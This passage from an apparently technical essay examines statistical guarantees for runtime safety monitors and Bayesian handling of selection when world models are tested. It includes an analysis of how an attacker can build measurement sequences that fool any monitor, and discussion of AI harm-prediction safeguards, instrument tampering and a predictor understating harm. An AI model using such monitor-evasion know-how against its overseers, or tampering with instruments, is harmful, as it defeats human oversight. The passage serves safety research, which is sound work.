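Conditioning on the alarm not having come too early divides the error rate by the probability of that event, which brings the rate back to 5 per cent. The same division inflates failure probabilities after a pass, but here the analyst allows for it in advance by testing at a stricter level. If survival is exponential and the candidate time is three average run lengths into service, the test has to use a level of 0.25 per cent.

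To estimate the conditions after a change, Saha and Ramdas calculate an interval for every candidate time of change and combine them all. They use confidence sequences, which stay valid when the data decide the stopping point. The error rate of the set of candidate times adds to that of the intervals. They warn that an interval based only on the data from the latest plausible time of change up to the alarm has no valid error rate, because the data determine both ends of that sample.

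In one simulation, the change came at observation 500 and the sets of candidate change times were meant to include the correct one 90 per cent of the time. They did so 91 to 94 per cent of the time and held 9 to 12 candidates on average. The simulation used known distributions before and after the change. The method needs a further assumption if the old conditions are uncertain. It also gives no information about the new conditions if the alarm was false, and after an alarm, engineers don't know whether it was false.

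When a monitor detects a change quickly, engineers have little data for refitting the model. With 13 observations after the change, they could estimate the new average only to within about half a standard deviation, even if they knew exactly when the change happened. That is too imprecise to support a new proof at the level of one failure in 100,000. The engineers can collect fresh data while the fallback operates, which avoids the selection bias, but a vehicle that crawls or stays in the depot will not encounter the conditions that the refitted model has to describe.

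### Switching when observations contradict the model

Designers of runtime assurance, the engineering practice of monitoring a controller and intervening when necessary, treat monitor error in quite different ways. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), the forerunner of their work on sets of models, use a monitor without probabilities. Their model describes movement by differential equations, and the system carries out a cycle:

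1. A model monitor checks whether the equations allow the last observed movement.
2. If they do, a controller monitor limits the next action to those that the proof covers.
3. If they don't, the system may take any action, because the proof no longer applies.

They prove that if the model is accurate, every state the system reaches is safe. This means that one of the four probabilities, the probability of failure given an accurate model, is zero. Conditioning on no alarm can only multiply it by some factor, so it stays zero.

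The model monitor also gives a guarantee when the world model is wrong, but only that the system has been safe so far if every movement has fit the equations. The next movement may violate the equations and cause a crash before the monitor can respond, so the probability of failure on the next step has no bound. The probability of failure over the whole procedure has no bound either, because the design has no safe fallback after a violation. A variant rewards the system for returning to conditions that the model describes, which is a sensible aim but gives no guarantee.

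In a simulation of adaptive cruise control with an accurate model, they ran the learned controllers from 12,848 starting states. Their controllers never crashed, while those from ordinary learning crashed from more than 10,000 of the states. They then made the model inaccurate by shifting the cars' relative position on 5 per cent of occasions, and their controllers crashed from between 3 and 7 of the states. In a further comparison, with shifts on half of all occasions, the basic design crashed from 41 states and the variant from 34.

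### Confidence in assumptions and in safety

Ruchkin and colleagues replace the yes-or-no monitor with one that outputs a probability. They list the assumptions a proof needs, build a monitor that estimates the chance that each one holds, and combine the estimates, for example by multiplying them.

One of their theorems concerns what happens when the assumptions fail. Let e_1 limit the chance that the real system is safe when it behaves in a way that the model can't explain, and let e_2 do the same for modelled behaviour that violates the assumptions. Then

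P(safe | assumptions violated) ≤ e_1 + e_2

This is an upper limit on safety, not a safety guarantee. If the assumptions are false, the system fails with probability at least 1 − e_1 − e_2.

Another theorem does bound the probability of failure. If the combined monitor never overstates the chance that the assumptions hold by more than e, then whenever it reports a confidence of p, the system is safe with probability at least p − e. An owner who runs the main controller only at confidence p or above therefore has a pass-conditional failure probability of at most 1 − p + e. This bound is an average over right and wrong worlds in the proportions in which they occur, and e must hold for the same mixture. The bound may fail if conditions in service differ from those in the data used to calibrate the monitors.

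The value of e is also hard to make small. In the worst-case analysis by Ruchkin and colleagues, multiplying perfectly calibrated estimates for two assumptions can overstate the chance that both hold by up to 25 percentage points, which happens at a confidence of one half. At a confidence of 0.99, the guaranteed chance that both hold is only 0.98. The analysis treats the assumptions as independent given the combined confidence, which Ruchkin and colleagues consider cautious unless violations share a cause, such as fog blinding two sensors at once.

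They tried squaring the product to make it more cautious. With neutral calibration, the squared version understated safety for an underwater vehicle but still overstated it by up to 17.5 points for a simulated car on a hill. They compared five ways of combining the monitors, and none was cautious in both cases.

In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) estimate safety directly. Before deployment, they divide the possible states into small regions, build a probabilistic model of the movements between them, and calculate the lowest chance of staying safe for the next T steps from each region. They store these figures in a table. During operation, the monitor looks up the regions where the system may currently be and averages their figures, weighted by the probability that the system is in each region.

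They call an estimate conservative if

P(safe for the next T steps | estimate = p) ≥ p for every p

and prove that theirs has this property if the model never overstates safety and the state estimates are well calibrated. The bound is on the probability of failure after a pass when the model is right. If the owner runs the main controller only while the estimate is at least 0.999, then at most one such period in 1,000 ends in failure, and no factor of 1/(1 − α) is necessary, because the estimate already takes account of what the monitor has observed.

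The model includes the vehicle's perception errors, which Cleaveland and colleagues estimate from simulations, so an error missing from the simulations can make the safety estimate too high. Their experiments with simulated water tanks supported the approach but couldn't check it for rare failures. The monitor in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses a range for each learned probability instead of a single value, so that it errs towards overestimating the risk.

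### Bounds calculated from misses and delays

A risk calculation can also include the monitor's own error rates. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes a method by S. Kaczmarek (*Neurocomputing*, 2026) that treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with measured miss and false-alarm rates and a known distribution of delays. Kaczmarek uses these to derive a bound on the risk of failure over a finite period. The bound applies to the failure probability of the whole procedure, so it is closer to what a regulator needs than a false-alarm rate is.

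As a rough example of such a bound, suppose a dangerous condition arises with probability 0.01 during a period of service. The monitor misses it 2 per cent of the time and raises the alarm too late 3 per cent of the time, and the fallback fails in 0.1 per cent of the cases it takes over. The risk from dangerous conditions is then at most 0.01 × (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.001), or 0.00051. False alarms add a further risk equal to their probability multiplied by the fallback's failure probability. Almost all of the 0.00051 comes from missed and late alarms, so the bound is reliable only if those two rates are measured accurately.

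*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) shows how uncertain a miss rate can be. For a monitor of faults in a robot's perception, it proves that

P(missed fault) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + D

where δ is the miss rate that the designers aim for, N is the number of recorded faults they use for calibration, and D measures how much the faults in service differ from the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 99 recorded faults, the middle term alone is 1 per cent. No amount of calibration data reduces D, and if the faults in service are of an entirely new kind, the bound is useless. The miss rate is not one of the four probabilities, but the whole-procedure figure depends on it.

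Reusing data can distort the miss rate too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a scheme that gets its failure modes and alarm thresholds from testing, so engineers need faults that weren't used in that testing to measure the miss rate fairly.

A controller may also drift towards the monitor's errors, just as it can towards the model's. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) deals with this by counting the monitor as wrong at a given step if even one of the actions it would allow is unsafe, whichever action the controller chooses. Let α_t be the probability of such an error at step t and η the probability that the design-time safety argument fails. The probability that anything goes wrong in T steps is then at most

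η + α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T

This limits the probability that the whole procedure fails during the run, for any controller. But the sum grows quickly. Keeping it below 0.00001 over 10,000 steps requires an average α_t of less than one in a billion.

All these calculations assume that the monitor makes errors at some rate. Al-Eryani studies mobile networks in which an attacker controls some of the measurements and can choose when an error occurs. The attacker may not have to falsify measurements, because they can deliberately cause a phone to have poor reception and let it report this accurately. Al-Eryani constructs two sequences of events, one safe and one unsafe, that produce identical measurements. Any monitor that relies on those measurements must either interrupt the safe sequence or miss the unsafe one.

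When measurements have no noise and an attacker controls q channels, a monitor can avoid this trap if and only if the remaining channels still determine the safety-relevant part of the state no matter which 2q channels are removed. Trustworthy measurements let the monitor tolerate more corrupted channels. In a model of a six-cell network, three counters that the attacker couldn't influence raised the number from two to six.

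When too few channels are trustworthy, Al-Eryani recommends acting on the worst state consistent with the measurements. Engineers can similarly verify a controller against every model that passed the test. A monitor that assumes the worst state doesn't miss a dangerous one, but an attacker can force the system into its fallback at will.

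## Whether a Bayesian calculation removes the selection problem

The corrections and monitors described so far mostly evaluate a procedure in one possible world at a time, without accounting for how probable each world is. Bayesian statistics includes those probabilities. The engineers give every candidate world a prior weight, its probability before the test. They multiply each weight by the probability of the test record in that world, then rescale the results to add up to one. The new weights are called the posterior.

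### Why the fact of passing adds nothing

Let θ be a world and y the complete test record. The posterior weight of θ is

P(θ | y) = P(θ) × P(y | θ) / P(y)

where P(y) is the sum of the numerator over all candidate worlds. The record determines whether the model passed, so somebody who knows y learns nothing more from hearing about the pass:

P(θ | y and pass) = P(θ | y)

In a Bayesian calculation, a record of 1,000 missions without an event is the same evidence whether the engineers would have rejected the model after an event or ignored it. The statistician Philip Dawid stated the general principle in 1994, writing that for a Bayesian "no further adjustment for selection is required". *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) quotes the passage.

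A Bayesian calculation doesn't make the proved number valid after the model passes the test. The proof covers only the world that the model describes, while the posterior also gives some weight to wrong models that would have passed.

### The running example with one rival

Suppose the engineers give the verified model a prior weight w and give the rest to a single rival world Q, in which the event rate p is 0.001. Missions are independent in both worlds. The probability of failure on the next mission after a pass is then

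P(F | pass) = [w × P_M(pass) × ε + (1 − w) × P_Q(pass) × p] / [w × P_M(pass) + (1 − w) × P_Q(pass)]

With w at 0.9, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The model passes with probability 0.99999^1000 = 0.990 if it is right and 0.999^1000 = 0.368 if the rival is.
2. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.9 × 0.990 = 0.891 and 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037.
3. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior weights of 0.960 and 0.040.
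4. The failure probability is 0.960 × 0.00001 + 0.040 × 0.001, or about 0.00005.

| Prior weight on the verified model | Posterior weight after a pass | Failure probability | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.000014 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.00005 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.00028 | 28 |

To keep the factor down to 1.1, the engineers would have to be 99.7 per cent sure of the model before the test.

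The factor also depends on how bad the rival is. With w at 0.9, it is 1.8 for a rival with an event rate of 0.0001 and 2.7 for one with a rate of 0.003. It is only 1.005 for a rate of 0.01, because a model that wrong almost never passes and so keeps almost no weight. Without a prior, these very bad worlds prevented any useful bound for a system that had passed.

The Bayesian calculation gives a failure probability averaged over the possible worlds. If the rival is the true world, passengers still face a failure probability of 0.001, whatever weight the engineers gave that world.

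A uniform prior is still a choice of prior. If the engineers treat every event rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the failure probability after 1,000 clean missions is 1/1,002, about a hundred times the proved number.

### Dawid's selection paradox

Dawid noticed that Bayesian estimates need no correction for selection, which many statisticians find hard to accept. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with an experiment on ten drugs, from which researchers pick the one with the largest measured effect. Luck probably contributed to that drug's result, so a classical statistician lowers the estimate, and lowers it further the more drugs were tested. A Bayesian with a fixed prior gives the same estimate whether the drug was the best of ten or the only one tested.

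In Senn's simulation, the true effects vary around zero with a variance of 1 and the measurement errors have a variance of 4, so the Bayesian estimate is one fifth of the measured effect. The ratio of true to measured effect was 0.19 for drugs picked at random and 0.20 for drugs picked because they came first out of ten. The prior had already pulled large measurements towards zero by the right amount, so selection needed no further correction.

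A flat prior doesn't pull estimates towards zero, and it often reproduces the uncorrected classical result. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 small effects and calculated 95 per cent intervals for the 932 that stood out. The intervals contained the true effect 95.3 per cent of the time with the prior that had generated the effects, but only 65.4 per cent of the time with a flat prior.

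Dawid blamed such failures on the prior, not Bayesian logic. In a comment on Senn (2013), *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, he added that sensitivity to the prior can be "enormously inflated" when people choose what to estimate after seeing the data.

Senn explains the paradox by pointing out how much knowledge a fixed prior assumes. Using one is like having already seen the true effects of thousands of drugs, so results for nine more add nothing. If the drugs are chemically related and nobody knows how well drugs of that class work, the other nine results become informative. In one of Senn's examples, the best drug has a measured effect of 3, the others average 1, and a fixed prior gives an estimate of 2. If all the drugs in the class have the same true effect, Senn's formula gives 1.14 for ten drugs. If their true effects differ enough, it gives slightly more than 2. In every version, once all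 ten results are known, knowing which was the largest adds no information.

World models written by one AI system are related in a similar way. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be good, with nine in ten of its models right, or poor, with one in ten right. When a model is wrong, the true event rate is 0.003. The engineers test three models on separate missions, the first two fail, and the third passes. If they consider only the third, they calculate a failure probability of 0.00015. But the two rejections are strong evidence that the AI is poor, and including them raises the probability to 0.00086.

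### When selection does matter

Selection adds nothing only when the calculation uses the full record. If the owner in the last example reports only the third model, a regulator who takes the report at face value will calculate a risk less than a fifth of the risk calculated from all the evidence. Bayes' rule still holds, but the regulator has used the probability of the test result instead of the probability of receiving such a report.

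Senn gives an example in which even a Bayesian with a fixed prior has to allow for selection. Researchers take 200 measurements of a single drug's effect, split them at random into ten groups of 20, and report only the group with the highest average. All ten groups are measurements of the same effect, so the nine unreported groups also contain information about it.

*On statistical inference under selection bias* (Mandel and Rinott, 2007) shows that a Bayesian interval can depend heavily on whether repeated experiments test different drugs or the same one. In its example, a scientist shows a statistician only experiments in which at most one of 20 patients had a bad reaction, and in the current experiment nobody did. The prior treats all reaction rates as equally likely. If each experiment tests a different drug with its own reaction rate, the 95 per cent interval for this drug's rate runs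 from 0.1 to 16 per cent, just as it would without selection. If the scientist kept testing one drug until a result qualified, the interval runs from 0.3 to 70 per cent.

The same thing would happen if the owner in the running example repeated the 1,000-mission test until one batch was free of events and reported only that batch. Such a batch would eventually turn up in either world, so the report is no evidence for the model and the weights don't change. With w at 0.9, the failure probability is 0.00011, more than twice the figure obtained by taking the report at face value.

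Rasines and Young recommend correcting for selection whenever the sampling process is unclear. Their correction divides the probability of the data in each world by the probability of selection there. In the running example, the only passing record is a clean one, so the two probabilities are equal and cancel, which again leaves the prior weights unchanged. This is correct if the owner retests until the model passes, but it discards evidence if the owner ran a single test and had agreed to report it whatever the outcome.

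Mandel and Rinott add that Bayesians can ignore selection only if they chose the model and the prior in advance. Suppose engineers give the model a weight of 0.5 and the pass raises it to 0.73. If they then adopt 0.73 as their prior and count the same pass again, they get a failure probability of 0.00013 instead of 0.00028. Revising a model to fit the records causes a similar problem. The revised model should get only the weight it would have had before anyone saw the records, which may be tiny if the engineers could have made thousands of other revisions.

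### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers may be able to defend a weight of 0.9 on the verified model but not a complete list of rival models with a probability for each. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and others introduced for safety-critical software in 2011, requires only a few beliefs like the 0.9 weight. Of the priors consistent with those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

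Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive this prior exactly. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the event rate is at most 0.00001 and has no other beliefs about it. After n clean missions, the worst prior for the next mission puts a weight of 0.9 on a rate of exactly 0.00001 and a weight of 0.1 on one higher rate, which is

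(1 + n × F) / (n + 1)

where F is the worst-case failure probability itself. Solving for both with n at 1,000 gives a rate of 0.00105 and a failure probability of 0.00005. The rival in the running example was therefore almost the worst possible. For prior weights of 0.99 and 0.5, the worst cases are 0.000014 and 0.00029.

The assessor no longer has to say how bad the rivals are, but the answer still depends on the weight. Further beliefs can lower the answer. If the assessor is also 99 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.0001, the worst case falls from 0.00005 to 0.00002.

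Salako and Muhammad stress that this conservatism is "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. For a claim about the next 1,000 missions, the worst higher rate is 0.00073. The chance of at least one failure is then 3.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the proof.

The beliefs also need evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give the example of an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.001, partly because the developers had to meet a strict industrial standard. With only that belief, the assessor could claim a failure probability no lower than about 0.001 after 1,000 clean missions, a hundred times the proved number. More operating experience can help. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity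 when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which owners deploy vehicles in stages to limit early risk while safe operation improves the conservative prediction.

### Doubt about independent missions

The calculations above assume that missions are independent. Salako and Zhao let assessors doubt this too. Their model has two unknowns, the probability x that the system fails on any one mission and the probability λ that it fails again on the mission after a failure. If λ equals x, the missions are independent. If λ is 1, every mission has the same outcome as the first, so a system with failure probability x produces a clean record with probability 1 − x however long the test lasts.

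In their main illustration, assessors want to show that x is at most 0.0001, a target once used for part of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They give a 5 per cent probability to failures clustering and another 5 per cent to failures being unusually spread out. An assessor who assumed independence would become almost certain that the target was met as clean tests accumulated. With both doubts included, worst-case confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero, and only the doubt about clustering causes the fall.

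A version of the running example shows why more clean tests can reduce confidence. Suppose the verified model has a weight of 0.99, and the other 0.01 goes to a world in which every mission fails in one season out of a hundred and no mission fails in the others. The engineers run all 1,000 test missions in one season. The test is clean with probability 0.99 in both worlds, so a clean result doesn't change the weights, and the failure probability for a mission in the next season is 0.00011.

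If the engineers instead run 100,000 missions without an event, the weight of the seasonal world rises to 2.6 per cent. The verified model predicts an average of one event in that many missions, whereas the seasonal world predicts none in a good season. After a million missions without an event, the seasonal world has more than 99 per cent of the weight. Running the missions in different seasons would solve this particular problem, but a longer test in the same season makes it worse.

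Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that doubt about independence does much less damage if the assessor gives some prior probability to the software having no faults at all. They suggest checking any assumption by seeing whether the conclusion changes under a slightly more general model. Their own model leaves out both software updates and stresses that recur at certain times or places, so it would need the same check.

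### Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible theory

The safeguard that Bengio and colleagues tested in a simulated game also uses prior weights, but it relies on the most pessimistic plausible theory and not on an average. They derive their main bound, which doesn't require independent data, as follows:

1. List the candidate theories and give each a prior weight. Let w* be the weight of the true one.
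2. Update the weights as data arrive. If the true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior weight does not rise on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that this posterior weight ever falls below δ × w* is at most δ.
3. Rank the theories by posterior weight. Keep each one that has at least a share c of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
4. If c is less than δ × w*, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives is then an upper bound on the true one.

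In the running example, with prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a δ of 0.01, c must be just below 0.001 to protect against the rival being true. After 1,000 clean missions, the rival still has 4 per cent of the weight, so the bound is 0.001. After about 4,800, the rival drops out and the bound falls to 0.00001. With a δ of one in a million, the rival drops out after about 14,000 clean missions.

This δ is an error rate over all possible records. If the rival is true but drops out by chance, the bound is wrong, and an operator who sees it cannot tell. Errors can also concentrate on dangerous actions. In Bengio and colleagues' simulated game, the bound with a high threshold c held for most actions, but it usually understated the danger of those that had a 50 per cent chance of causing harm.

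### A true world with no prior weight

A world with a prior weight of zero keeps a weight of zero whatever the data. Suppose the engineers give prior weight only to event rates of 0.00001 and 0.001 per mission, but the true rate is 0.0001. There is about a 25 per cent chance that 14,000 missions will pass without an event. If they do, Bengio and colleagues' method would give a bound of 0.00001, a tenth of the true rate, with a stated error probability of one in a million.

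More data would make the engineers more confident in the wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on whichever listed theories are closest to it in relative entropy, a measure of how well they predict the data. At the true rate, 100,000 missions would produce about ten events. The verified model predicts one and the rival predicts a hundred, so the verified model is closer in relative entropy and the posterior would settle almost entirely on it.

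An ordinary model test would catch this error. If the verified model were right, the chance of ten or more events in 100,000 missions would be about one in ten million. Posterior weights compare the listed theories only with one another, so engineers still need a test that compares the best of them with the data. Senn doubts that such checking is Bayesian, and notes that the statistician George Box argued strongly that it isn't.

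*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* (2026), a forum post, argues that nobody can check Bengio and colleagues' condition independently. Ensuring that the list includes a theory that is right about everything relevant to harm means ensuring that the world model is adequate, which is the original problem. The objection is fair for a system that operates in an open-ended environment, but in a narrower setting engineers might be able to list every possibility, as they could for the values of one physical quantity.

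Conservative Bayesian inference better handles an event rate missing from the assessor's list, because it doesn't require a list and the worst-case prior can put its weight on any rate the stated beliefs allow. But it still gives no weight to a world in which the event rate changes after the test, because the statistical model excludes that world. Salako and Zhao's method includes some of the excluded worlds, but only those that its two unknowns can describe.

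The engineers could instead reserve the whole weight 1 − w for any world at all, including one that passes every test and then fails on every mission. The failure probability after a pass could then be as high as

[w × P_M(pass) × ε + (1 − w)] / [w × P_M(pass) + (1 − w)]

If a right model nearly always passes, this is close to ε + (1 − w). With a prior weight w of 0.9 on the verified model, it is about 0.1. To claim 0.00002, the engineers would need w to be about 0.99999. No test could provide that weight, because the worst rival models pass at least as easily as a right one.

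Giving such a rival theory some weight at least makes the doubt explicit. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm occurs and the other about when instruments record it. The two theories predict the same data as long as the instruments work, so their relative weights don't change during that time. If c is low enough, the safeguard probably keeps both theories and can treat tampering with the instruments as harmful.

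A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proposes training an AI to approximate the posterior and using its predictions of harm to decide which outputs to release. Under stated assumptions about training, the paper puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a predictor that understates harm in the coordinated way a serious catastrophe would require. It measures safety against the posterior, not the true world, and leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.
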